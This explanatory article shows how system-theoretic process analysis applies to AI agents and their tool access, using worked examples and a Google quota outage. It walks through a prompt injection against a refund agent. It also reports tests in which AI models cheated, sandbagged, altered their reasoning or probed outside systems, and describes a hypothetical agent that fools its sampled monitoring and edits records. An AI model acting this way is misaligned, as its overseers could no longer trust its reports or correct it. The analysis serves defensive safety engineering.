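# System-theoretic process analysis applied to AI agents and their tool access

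## How the method works: losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways a system could do harm, ideally before building it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, developed it from her model of why accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Engineers have used STPA on aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants. Some now use it on AI agents, programs in which an AI model takes actions in other computer systems.

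Every method of hazard analysis rests on an assumption about what causes accidents. Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens", and an investigator who assumes that broken parts cause accidents will look for broken parts. In STAMP, an accident is a failure of control, meaning that someone or something should have kept the system's behaviour within safe limits and did not, whether or not any equipment broke.

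### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the main guide to the method, describes accidents in which no part failed. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

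In another case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Older methods have trouble with such cases because they search for failures. An engineer doing failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the components one at a time and writes down how each could fail and what would follow. An engineer drawing a fault tree starts from the accident and works back, through AND and OR branches, to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Given a probability for each failure, the engineer can calculate one for the accident. The calculation assumes that failures occur at random and independently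 of each other, and that components behave the same way alone as they do in the finished system. Leveson accepts that these assumptions were reasonable for the electromechanical systems of the 1960s. They fit software badly because a program can do exactly what its requirements specify every time and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong.

Reliability and safety are different properties. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but not as safe. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but can't determine whether it is safe without knowing what plant it will be used in. The same holds for a line of code or a single human action.

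STAMP includes component failures among the causes of accidents and adds other causes. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. That claim comes from the people who develop and teach the method.

### What a controller needs

If accidents come from inadequate control, an analyst needs to know what adequate control takes. *Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions, which go back to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby:

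- a goal, such as a temperature to maintain;
- a means of acting on the process;
- a model of the process, so that the controller can tell what state it is in and what a given action would do to it;
- observation of the process, so that the model stays true.

A household thermostat meets all four conditions because it has a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a simple rule that links the boiler to the warmth of the room, and a thermometer. In STPA, the model inside a controller is called its "process model". Engineers often call it the controller's "beliefs", whether the controller is a thermostat or a pilot, without implying that a controller has a mind.

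Many accidents happen because a controller's process model no longer matches the actual state of the system. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the car deck doors open because he thought they were shut. Leveson traces another accident through the control loop in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*. Software on an Airbus A320 blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, while the aircraft was in the air. On a wet runway in Warsaw, the wheels hydroplaned and the signals reaching the software indicated that the aircraft had not landed. The pilots, who were also controllers, knew that it had and commanded reverse thrust. The software blocked the command because its model was wrong, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

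A controller also needs to receive observations in time. Signals take time to travel, processes take time to respond, and sensors report only at intervals, so the controller can easily act on an outdated state.

Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance policies, laws and company bonus schemes. An analyst can therefore put a brake, a pilot, an airline and a regulator in one diagram and ask the same questions about each.

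### The four steps of STPA

An analyst using STPA defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and then works out how each could occur. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the steps with the wheel brakes of an airliner.

#### Losses and hazards

A loss involves something stakeholders value, such as a life, equipment, a mission, a reputation or confidential records. The stakeholders decide which losses count. A hazard is a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Hazards differ from losses in that the system's engineers can control them. For example, a nuclear plant's engineers control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the distance to the nearest town, which determine whether the release kills anyone. The release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss.

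A usable hazard identifies the system and the condition to prevent, as in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight", along with the losses that condition can lead to. Component failures such as "brake failure" are possible causes of hazards, and an analyst who lists one as a hazard will tend to miss the other causes. A hazard also shouldn't be a state the system needs to be in to do its job. Being in flight isn't a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas advise stopping at about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", since the hazards are supposed to define it.

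Each hazard can be inverted into a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards, the constraint is that they must satisfy those standards. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if prevention fails. If two aircraft do come too close, the violation must be detected and a collision prevented. Neither kind should specify a technical solution at this stage, because choosing one early can rule out better ones.

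#### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram of the system as a set of feedback loops. Controllers with more authority are placed higher, so commands go down and feedback goes up. In the airliner, air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above an automatic brake controller, and the brake controller is above the brakes. Everything in the middle of the diagram both controls and is controlled, as the brake controller controls the brakes and is controlled by the crew.

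Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually with some supervision of whatever carries them out. Triggering a response is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to react, but has no authority over it and does not manage the airspace. They add that mistaking who controls whom rarely matters much. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, the problem should still turn up later, when the analyst asks what happens if that feedback is missing.

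An arrow in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, so a command may still be ignored and feedback may still be inaccurate. To find out which feedback a controller needs, the analyst starts from its responsibilities. The brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires feedback on wheel speed. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that receives no feedback from the process it controls, or two controllers that can send contradictory commands to the same device.

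#### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four types, shown here with the automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The brakes stay off during the landing roll.
- The controller gives a command that causes a hazard. The brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
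- The controller gives a suitable command at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too many seconds after touchdown.
- The controller stops a command too soon or keeps it up too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The fourth type applies only to commands that last over time. If the brake controller sent separate "start" and "stop" signals, a premature stop would count as a command at the wrong time. For a command that carries a quantity, the analyst also considers too much, too little and the wrong direction. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, meaning that they cover every way a command can go wrong, but an analyst may still miss some of the contexts in which it does.

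A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake controller | provides | the brake command | during a normal takeoff | Aircraft decelerates after the point at which it is committed to taking off |

A command in the design is unsafe only in certain contexts, since designers would have left out one that was always unsafe. Beginners tend to replace the context with the outcome ("provides the brake command, resulting in a collision") or with a mistaken belief ("when it believes the aircraft is landing"). Designers can't act on the outcome alone, and the belief is a cause, which belongs to the next step. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, the crew may be able to override brakes that come on during takeoff, but no one would design the brakes to do that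 and rely on the crew to notice.

Each unsafe control action becomes a constraint on one controller. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for each type: the controller shall give the command in a specified situation, shall not give it in a specified situation, shall give it within a set number of seconds of an event, or shall stop giving it within a set number of seconds of an event.

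#### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller would issue an unsafe control action, or why a correct command might have no effect or the wrong one. Each of these problems has two possible sources, so there are four classes of scenario. Google engineers, writing for USENIX, a computing association, used the same four classes when they applied the method to their own software.

Problems in the controller include hardware faults, bad decision rules and slow processing. For example, a brake controller that takes too long to compute brakes too late. A working controller can also act wrongly because its feedback is wrong. During anti-skid braking, the wheel speed can briefly read zero, and a controller that relies on this reading stops braking because the aircraft appears to have stopped. Problems can also occur on the command path, as when a wiring error keeps a correct brake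 signal from reaching the brakes. In the controlled process, the brakes can grip while the wheels still slide over the wet runway.

A scenario should describe the full sequence of events from the state of the system to the hazard. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list causes on their own ("sensor failure", "loss of power"), which hides how several harmless-looking factors combine. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could bring about each scenario. STPA-Sec is the version of the method that covers this question.

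Each result refers to the one before it, so an engineer can trace a requirement in the finished design back through the scenario, the unsafe control action and the hazard to the loss it is meant to prevent.

### CAST: the same ideas after an accident

After a loss, investigators can use Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to explain how control failed in that case, whereas STPA looks for all the ways it could fail. *Engineering a Safer World* warns against ending the investigation at "operator error". The investigator assumes that people meant well and asks why their actions made sense to them, given what they knew and the pressure they were under.

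The book sets out nine steps. Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, use a later version with five:

1. Assemble the basic information: the losses, hazards, constraints and events.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Analyse the part each component played in the loss, and why.
4. Identify flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
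5. Draw up a programme of improvements.

In one case, a health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. A later review found that the Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, and used cost as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so they had lower claims and the model gave them lower scores.

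The model predicted claims, as its developers had trained it to do, so in step three the investigators examine the people around it. The engineers knew little of the medical and social context and had no better measure of need available. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not inspect. Neither group received any feedback on how it performed in use. The doctors trusted the scores, and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves, so Walsh and colleagues do not consider a doctor's sign-off a sufficient remedy. They recommend predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results so that disparities are visible. They also suggest having the model audit the doctors' decisions.

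Walsh and colleagues also reviewed 100 harmful or nearly harmful incidents from a public AI incident database and sorted them into seven losses and 14 hazards. Neither list was specific to AI. For example, vehicles came too close to things, and institutions withheld benefits from people who should have received them. The researchers think the unsafe control actions and the scenarios behind them may be specific to AI.

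### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. Given a task, it plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans the next step, until the task is done or something stops it. In STPA, the agent is a controller, its tool calls are control actions, and the results it reads are feedback.

A tool is a function that the program around the model makes available to it, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or deletes a file. The developer supplies a name, a description and a list of parameters for each tool. The model produces a request with values for those parameters, and the surrounding program runs the function and returns the result. An agent's tool access is the set of tools, credentials and permissions through which it can affect anything outside itself, for example by issuing a refund.

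The AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this exchange, in November 2024. A server declares its tools in a fixed format, and any agent program that supports the protocol can list and call them, so developers no longer have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and service. Connecting one server can give an agent dozens of new tools.

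Prompt injection occurs when an agent takes text in the material it reads as an instruction. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of emails and web pages as one sequence of text, and no marking reliably establishes which parts have authority. Anyone who can add a sentence to the material can therefore try to give the agent orders. On the control diagram, the injected text arrives as feedback but has the effect of a command from a higher-level controller.

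### An illustration: an agent that issues refunds

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that answers customers' messages. The agent has one tool, issue_refund, which takes an order number and an amount. The shop's payment service holds the order records, supplies the relevant one when a conversation opens, and pays the refunds. It rejects any single refund above $100, and larger claims go to a human supervisor. The supervisor can raise the limit temporarily or switch the tool off, and receives a list of all refunds every morning. Under the shop's terms, customers have 30 days to return an item, and the shop has 14 days to pay once the warehouse confirms the return.

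One loss and one hazard are enough here:

- L-1: The shop or a customer loses money.
- H-1: The shop's payments on an order do not match what it owes under its refund terms [L-1].

Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that payments must match what the shop owes. A second constraint is that if they do not match, the shop must detect the error and correct it while it still can.

The control structure has the supervisor at the top, the agent below, and the payment service at the bottom. The supervisor's command to raise the limit goes directly to the payment service, bypassing the agent. The structure is weak on one of the four conditions for control. The supervisor has a goal, a means of acting and a fair idea of how the agent works, but observes the agent only once a day. The supervisor does not see a mistaken refund made at ten in the morning until the next day, and so can correct errors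 of this size but cannot prevent them.

A call to issue_refund ends as soon as the agent makes it, so it can't be stopped too soon or continued too long. The supervisor's change to the limit stays in effect, so the fourth entry uses that action instead.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The agent does not call issue_refund when 14 days are about to pass since the warehouse confirmed a return [H-1] | The agent must call issue_refund within 14 days of a confirmed return |
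| Given wrongly | UCA-2: The agent calls issue_refund when the shop owes nothing on the order [H-1] | The agent must not call issue_refund when the shop owes nothing on the order |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: The agent calls issue_refund before the warehouse has confirmed the return [H-1] | The agent must wait for the warehouse's confirmation |
| Applied too long | UCA-4: The supervisor raises the limit to $1,000 for a product recall and leaves it there after the recall has ended [H-1] | The supervisor must restore the $100 limit when the recall ends |

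An agent may still break these constraints, and the scenarios are used to find out why. The controller and feedback scenarios explain UCA-2. In the other two, the agent makes a correct call but the hazard still arises.

| Where the trouble lies | Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The record shows that the customer bought the item 90 days ago and never returned it. The customer argues at length, and the agent pays | The payment service must reject a refund on any order that does not qualify, whatever the agent sends |
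| Feedback | A member of staff refunds the order by telephone while the chat is open. The agent still has the old record and pays again | The payment service must supply a fresh record immediately before each refund |
| Path of the command | The agent makes one call. The connection times out, the network software sends the call again, and two calls arrive | The payment service must pay once for each decision, however many copies of the call arrive |
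| Controlled process | The payment service sends the money to a closed account. The bank returns it, but the order still shows as refunded | The payment service must reopen the refund and alert the supervisor when money comes back |

All four constraints in this table apply to the payment service, although only one of the four scenarios starts there. A developer who tried to make refunds safe by improving only the model would address the first scenario at best.

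In another version of the feedback scenario, a customer attacks the agent by pasting a fake warehouse notice into the chat, with a claim that the parcel has arrived and an instruction to refund the order now. The agent complies, so the prompt injection has caused UCA-3. To prevent this, the warehouse must confirm returns directly to the payment service over a channel that customers cannot write to, and the payment service must refuse to pay without that confirmation. The $100 limit helps little because it caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. Fifty customers who copy the same notice could collect close to $5,000 before the supervisor opens the morning list. The payment service therefore also needs a cap on the day's total, and the supervisor needs an alert well before the agent reaches it.

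## Separating what an AI system can do from the control people have over it

The caps and alerts at the end of the refund example leave the AI model exactly as it was. They change what the shop can do about the model's mistakes. An analyst who draws a control structure around an agent has three questions to answer, and each has its own place in the diagram:

- Capability: what is the model able to do? The answer belongs inside the agent's box.
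- Tool access: which of its actions can reach anything outside it? The answer is the set of arrows leading down from the box.
- Control: who can constrain, observe, reverse or stop those actions? The answer lies with the controllers above the agent, the limits they set and the feedback they receive.

The refund agent's model can read an order record and follow a customer's argument. It can probably also write software and forge an invoice, but its only tool pays refunds of up to $100. People control the agent through that limit, the supervisor's morning list and off switch, and the shop's ability to ask customers to return money they should not have received.

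### Changing one thing at a time

If the questions are separate, it should be possible to change the level of risk by changing one answer and keeping the other two fixed.

Control is the easiest to change. Suppose the payment service alerts the supervisor after the fifth refund in an hour, and the supervisor switches the tool off at once. The fake warehouse notices then cost the shop about $500 instead of close to $5,000, even though the model is just as easy to deceive and has the same tool.

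*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can write persuasive messages, but can use that ability to email strangers only if someone connects it to a mail server. The playbook divides tool access into "affordances", the resources and opportunities for action that a system has, and "permissions", what it may do with them. A system might be able to open a social media site and read the posts but have no permission to publish any. It might also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so the permission has no effect until someone adds the connection. An inventory of an agent's access therefore needs to cover both, because a new connection that looks harmless can activate a forgotten permission.

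Capability is harder to change on its own, because a developer who swaps one model for another changes more than what the system can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put several OpenAI models in simulated computer networks to see whether they would attack targets outside their authorised task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed one in a smaller set of tests.

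Greater skill and greater willingness may each explain part of that rise. Stix and colleagues also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from propensity, which is what it tends to do in real use. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes another set of AISI tests, in which five leading models went through 475 runs each. All five cheated, and the stronger models did not cheat more often than the weaker ones. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how developers had trained and aligned each model. An analyst who knows only what a model can do therefore can't predict how often it will overstep.

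AISI also ran the supply-chain test after telling Astra more clearly that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. The attacks became much rarer, even though the model and simulated tools were the same. The instruction is still a weak form of control, because Astra had often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and gone past them anyway.

### What "control" and "loss of control" mean here

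AI safety researchers use the phrase "AI control" in a narrower sense. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, describes alignment and control as two ways to make models safe to deploy. Alignment aims to give a model the right goals and behaviour, while control uses mechanisms that detect and halt a model when it acts in a misaligned way. In an STPA diagram, such a mechanism is one controller among many, alongside the engineer who reads its alerts, the manager who decides how many engineers to hire, and the regulator. In *STPA & AI Control*, a talk about preventing a coding agent from leaking sensitive code, Mylius (2025) recommends STPA because it brings in organisational, operational and human factors that AI safety work often overlooks.

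"Loss of control" varies even more in meaning. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues likewise exclude small, easily contained events, which they call "deviations". One of their examples is a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. In STAMP, people lose control whenever a system violates its safety constraints. Operator's purchase counts as a loss of control if those constraints required the agent to get consent before spending money. This definition lets the same analysis cover both an unwanted purchase and a catastrophe, but an analyst who reports a "loss of control" has to say how serious it is.

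### The simplest arrangement: a person in charge of a system with AI in it

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from this wide meaning. It is meant to give AI safety researchers a common way to describe how control fails, and engineers a list of prompts for finding such failures in their own systems. Earlier work, such as Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), had applied STPA to a single AI system.

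Like anything in the middle of a control structure, an AI model can act as a controller, making decisions from what it observes and pursuing the goals it has learned, and as part of a controlled process that people train, monitor and correct. The refund agent has both roles, since it commands the payment service and answers to the supervisor. Barrett and colleagues sketch several arrangements, including an automated controller between people and the process, a person who takes advice from an AI, layers of management and regulators, and systems under attack from outside.

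The analysis covers only the simplest control loop. A human controller sends commands through an actuator, the mechanism that carries them out, to a controlled process that contains an AI. A sensor, the mechanism that observes the process, sends information back to the controller. The analysis covers only the system in operation and leaves out malicious people and groups of agents.

This arrangement puts the AI and all its tools in one box. The control actions under study are people's commands to change the AI's instructions, add safeguards to its interface, replace it, or shut it down. Individual tool calls, such as issuing a refund, don't appear, so the framework is useful mainly for studying the control people have over the AI. An analyst who wants to know which tool calls could cause harm has to separate the agent from its tools and treat the agent as a controller.

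Barrett and colleagues then consider each part of the control loop and ask how an AI in the controlled process could cause it to fail. They use "control algorithm" to mean the rules a controller follows when choosing commands, even when the controller is a person.

| Part of the loop | What it is here | Ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | How people decide what to do about the AI | Nobody has set adequate limits. The business depends on the AI too much to switch it off. People relax the limits after a quiet period. They decide too slowly |
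| Process model | What people believe about the AI | They are wrong about its goals, overrate or underrate its abilities, or miss a change in the conditions it works under |
| Controlled process | The system with the AI in it | The AI does not carry out a command |
| Actuators | Prompt updates, new safeguards, replacement, shutdown | A command takes effect too late. The AI manipulates the authentication check so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor |
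| Sensors | Monitoring of the system's behaviour | Information is wrong, missing or late, or the AI has altered it |

Several of people's mistaken beliefs about a model start in testing. Developers may think they trained a model to pursue one goal when the reward they used favoured a slightly different one, and their tests may not distinguish the two. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is in use. People may underrate a model's abilities and use safeguards meant for a weaker one, or overrate them and rely on the model for work it can't do.

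Barrett and colleagues don't assume that an AI is at fault when it ignores a command. The AI may have goals of its own, or rank its goals differently than its designers intended. It may also understand the system better than the controller does, and refuse the command because obeying it would create a hazard.

### Two ways to read the same table

The results go into a table of about 20 rows, which can be read in either direction. One row begins with the hazard that the system fails to meet a safety constraint. The control action is the choice between leaving the AI running and using the kill switch. The unsafe control action is that the controller does not give the command, or gives it for the wrong length of time. The cause is that the controller is wrong about the AI's goals, and the AI complies only with commands that don't interfere with its actual goals. The last column lists the characteristics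 of AI behind this cause, which are misalignment, agency and awareness of its own situation.

An engineer responsible for a particular system starts with the hazard and looks for its causes. This limits the work to causes that lead to a listed hazard. It also avoids assuming that a cause always comes before its hazard, since the two can arise together. Barrett and colleagues take this advice from Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), which recommends working from the top down.

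A policymaker is more likely to read the same rows from cause to effect. Someone considering a rule about deceptive models can start with deception, see which control failures it can cause, and decide whether to prevent the deception or limit its effects.

### An intelligence agency that monitors chats

Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on a hypothetical case. A national intelligence agency has legal authority to read the group chats of people it suspects of terrorist motives. It gives the job to an AI agent, which can also use the internet, news feeds and other intelligence data. When the agent detects plans for a bombing, it flags the conversation to a human intelligence officer. It does not flag other conversations, but the system records them so people can check a sample later.

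The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bombing threat that nobody has identified. The controllers are the people who oversee the system. The agent and the officer who receives the flags are both part of the controlled process.

The controllers get feedback by reading samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. They also sometimes learn of a threat from another source and can check whether the agent flagged it. They can update the agent, make it more sensitive to certain terms, add or exclude terms, or have someone screen the flagged conversations before the agency acts on them.

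| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controllers do not withdraw or modify an agent that performs badly |
| Given wrongly | The controllers update an agent that needs no update, which may cause errors elsewhere |
| Wrong time or order | The controllers withdraw or modify the agent too late |
| Wrong duration | The controllers withdraw the agent, come to believe it is safe, and put it back into use |

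The last entry depends on a mistaken belief, which Leveson and Thomas would leave for the next step. Under their rules, the entry would be that the controllers end the agent's suspension before anyone has corrected the fault. The list of losses also omits harm to people the agent wrongly flags, even though the controllers are supposed to keep false alarms within limits and one of the scenarios mentions people affected by them. Without that loss, an analyst could make the system look safer just by having it flag more people.

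The loss scenarios are grouped by part of the control loop. Some don't require anything unusual of the AI. The controllers may be unable to define good monitoring, so the agent looks for too much or too little. They may misestimate its error rate from the samples, or keep using it despite seeing its mistakes because they have come to depend on it. Adding a keyword may change how the agent handles unrelated conversations. On the actuator side, approval and testing may delay an update while the people under surveillance change how they talk.

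In another scenario, the agent discovers patterns in the data that predict a bombing better than the terms its controllers chose, and begins to flag conversations that match those patterns. A controller who checks a sample finds unflagged conversations that contain the chosen terms. This looks like a fault, so the controller orders the agent to use the chosen terms again, and the agency becomes more likely to miss a bomb. The controller acted sensibly on the available feedback, but that feedback measured whether the agent followed instructions, not whether it found threats. Comparing the agent's flags with threats discovered in other ways would help more.

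In the sensor scenarios, the agent deceives its controllers. It has information about how they sample its decisions, so it can predict which ones they will check. It follows instructions on those decisions and ignores instructions on the rest. The controllers conclude that it works well and leave it in service, which is the first unsafe control action in the table. In a variation, the agent edits the recorded conversations so that its decisions appear correct.

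The generic table lists deception, a characteristic of the AI, as the cause of false information of this kind. The three questions give a fuller account. To predict the sample, the agent needs the capability to do so and access to the sampling method, which it doesn't need for its work. To edit the record, it needs permission to write to it. The controllers also rely on a check that the agent can influence. The agency may not know how to make a model honest, but it can choose samples at random after the agent has finished and store the conversations where the agent can't change them.

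Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, and many rows of the generic table fitted the case. This is modest evidence, because they wrote the table and invented the case themselves. They did not compare their framework with any other, and they do not claim that it is the best available or that it finds every hazard.

### When capability weakens control

The main objection to this separation is that an AI's capability affects how well people can control it. A faster or more knowledgeable AI leaves its overseers with poorer feedback and less accurate beliefs, even if their authority and off switch are unchanged. Barrett and colleagues include this among the causes of failure they list, drawing on the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion*. If events move faster than a person can react, the person has to predict what the AI will do, and is likely to get it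 wrong. If the AI is also working against the person, the outcome may depend on which of them can observe, decide and act faster.

Overseers now rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a task. OpenAI tested how well its models could alter that text when told to. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 61% of the time, Sol about 16% and GPT-5.5 Thinking less than 2%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, so a person monitoring its reasoning would have had nothing to read.

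After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one researcher concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, looks at the problem more broadly, drawing on the literature and interviews with 25 experts. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing oversight techniques largely work on today's systems because those systems reason in text, have limited ability to game tests, and have internal representations that people can interpret. Any of these properties could be lost as developers build new systems, and the report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse.

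A system's capabilities can also widen its access to tools. AISI once gave a model a test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the set-up. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Help Net Security reports that the model did no damage, but could have got in if AISI had built those systems less securely. Stix and colleagues expect that much more advanced systems may persuade people to give them more access.

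An analyst must answer separately what an AI system can do and how much control people have over it, though one answer can affect the other. An arrow in the diagram doesn't guarantee that the model will obey a command, so the analyst should also examine cases where it evades commands.

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with one that handles ten times as many chats. Tool access is the same and the supervisor still gets one list a day, but the list is now ten times as long. An analyst who assesses the agent's capabilities and the supervisor's control separately can see that the supervisor's feedback no longer suits the agent. A single overall risk score would not show what to fix. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats safeguards that lag behind a model's capabilities as a hazard in itself.

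Astra's results are another reason to give separate answers, because a single answer on whether it was safer than Sol would leave out one of two findings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious signs of misalignment for Astra as for Sol. By that measure the newer model behaved better, but its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Separating what a model can do from the control people have over it can expose a mismatch only if someone has measured both. A model may deliberately perform below its ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI's tests of Astra found examples. The analyst then records too low a capability, and the safeguards appear to match it. UK AISI says that many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked, so some loss of oversight could also go unnoticed.

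### Alignment and superintelligent systems

Barrett and colleagues assume that more capable AI systems exist and ask how people could lose control of them. They don't address whether anyone should train or deploy such systems. Their table lists misaligned goals as a cause of failed control, but they don't offer a method for giving a model better goals.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework could apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, and say there can be no evidence on this yet. One reason for hope is that engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. They don't take the comparison far, because an AI might differ greatly from a workforce in its speed, in how hard it pursues a goal, and in how widely it could deceive.

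People may also be unable to control a superintelligent system, in which case no effective control structure for one exists. Barrett and colleagues think trying to draw one could still be worthwhile, because the designers might learn from it that they should not build the system.

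## Google's quota software: a hazard with no broken part

An analyst studying an AI model has to guess at much of what happens inside the controller. Google's engineers have used STPA on ordinary software, where they can read the controller's rules line by line. In one case, a 2021 outage, a program followed its rules correctly and deprived a critical service of computing power.

### The 2021 outage

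Some of Google's internal services have a quota, which limits the computing resources they can use. Quota that a service never uses is wasted, so a program known as the quota rightsizer monitors usage and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, the USENIX article that uses the four classes of loss scenario, describe what happened:

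1. The rightsizer received a figure for a critical service's usage that was too low.
2. It calculated a new quota from that figure, as its designers intended. The new quota was far below what the service was really using.
3. It held the cut for several weeks. The designers had added this delay so that someone could step in if a new quota was wrong.
4. The system sent no notice of the pending cut to anyone.
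5. The delay ran out, the cut took effect, and a significant outage followed.

Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same outage and puts the delay at 30 days. In that account, no engineer was monitoring the indicators that the cut was coming. Either way, the people who could have stopped the cut didn't know about it.

The rightsizer had no fault, but the software that supplied the usage figure may have had one. That figure came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not explain why it was wrong. If the cause was a bug, an engineer looking for bugs might have found it. But even with the bug fixed, the rightsizer would still have acted on any figure it received, and the delay would still have protected nobody.

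### The control loop and the unsafe command

In the control structure, the rightsizer is the controller and the quota system is the controlled process. The rightsizer sends commands to reduce a service's quota and receives the service's current usage as feedback. Engineers are above the rightsizer in this structure and can stop a pending cut, but only if they receive feedback about it.

The unsafe control action is a quota cut that goes too far:

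| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota rightsizer | provides | a quota reduction | when the new quota is below what the service requires | A service lacks the resources it needs to run |

Inverting it gives the constraint that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. Its designers would surely have agreed, but the system could still break this rule through any of the four classes of loss scenario. Falzone and Treynor Sloss work out only the feedback scenario, and the other examples in this table are invented.

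| Where the trouble lies | Loss scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller | The usage figure is right, but the rightsizer bases the cut on a quiet month and leaves too little for the busiest week of the year |
| Feedback | The usage calculation goes wrong and produces a figure that is too low. The rightsizer cuts the quota to match |
| Path of the command | Usage rises and the rightsizer cancels a pending cut, but the cancellation never reaches the quota system |
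| Controlled process | The quota system receives a small, correct cut and applies it twice |

Before the analysis, Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood much less about the figures that fed it. Holthaus considers this typical of developers, most of whom design the path of their commands carefully and spend little or no time on the feedback. When Google's STPA specialists start working with a new team, they often find feedback missing as soon as they draw the control structure. In one diagram with only four boxes, they saw immediately that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

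The diagrams Google's engineers normally use make such gaps hard to see. A dataflow diagram shows data moving between programs but doesn't distinguish commands from feedback or show which program controls which. It can also have more than 100 boxes, whereas Holthaus says a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15.

Improving the rightsizer's feedback involved redesigning parts of Google's software that had seemed unrelated to it. A stricter reliability target for the rightsizer would not have helped, since a more reliable rightsizer would still have made the same harmful cut.

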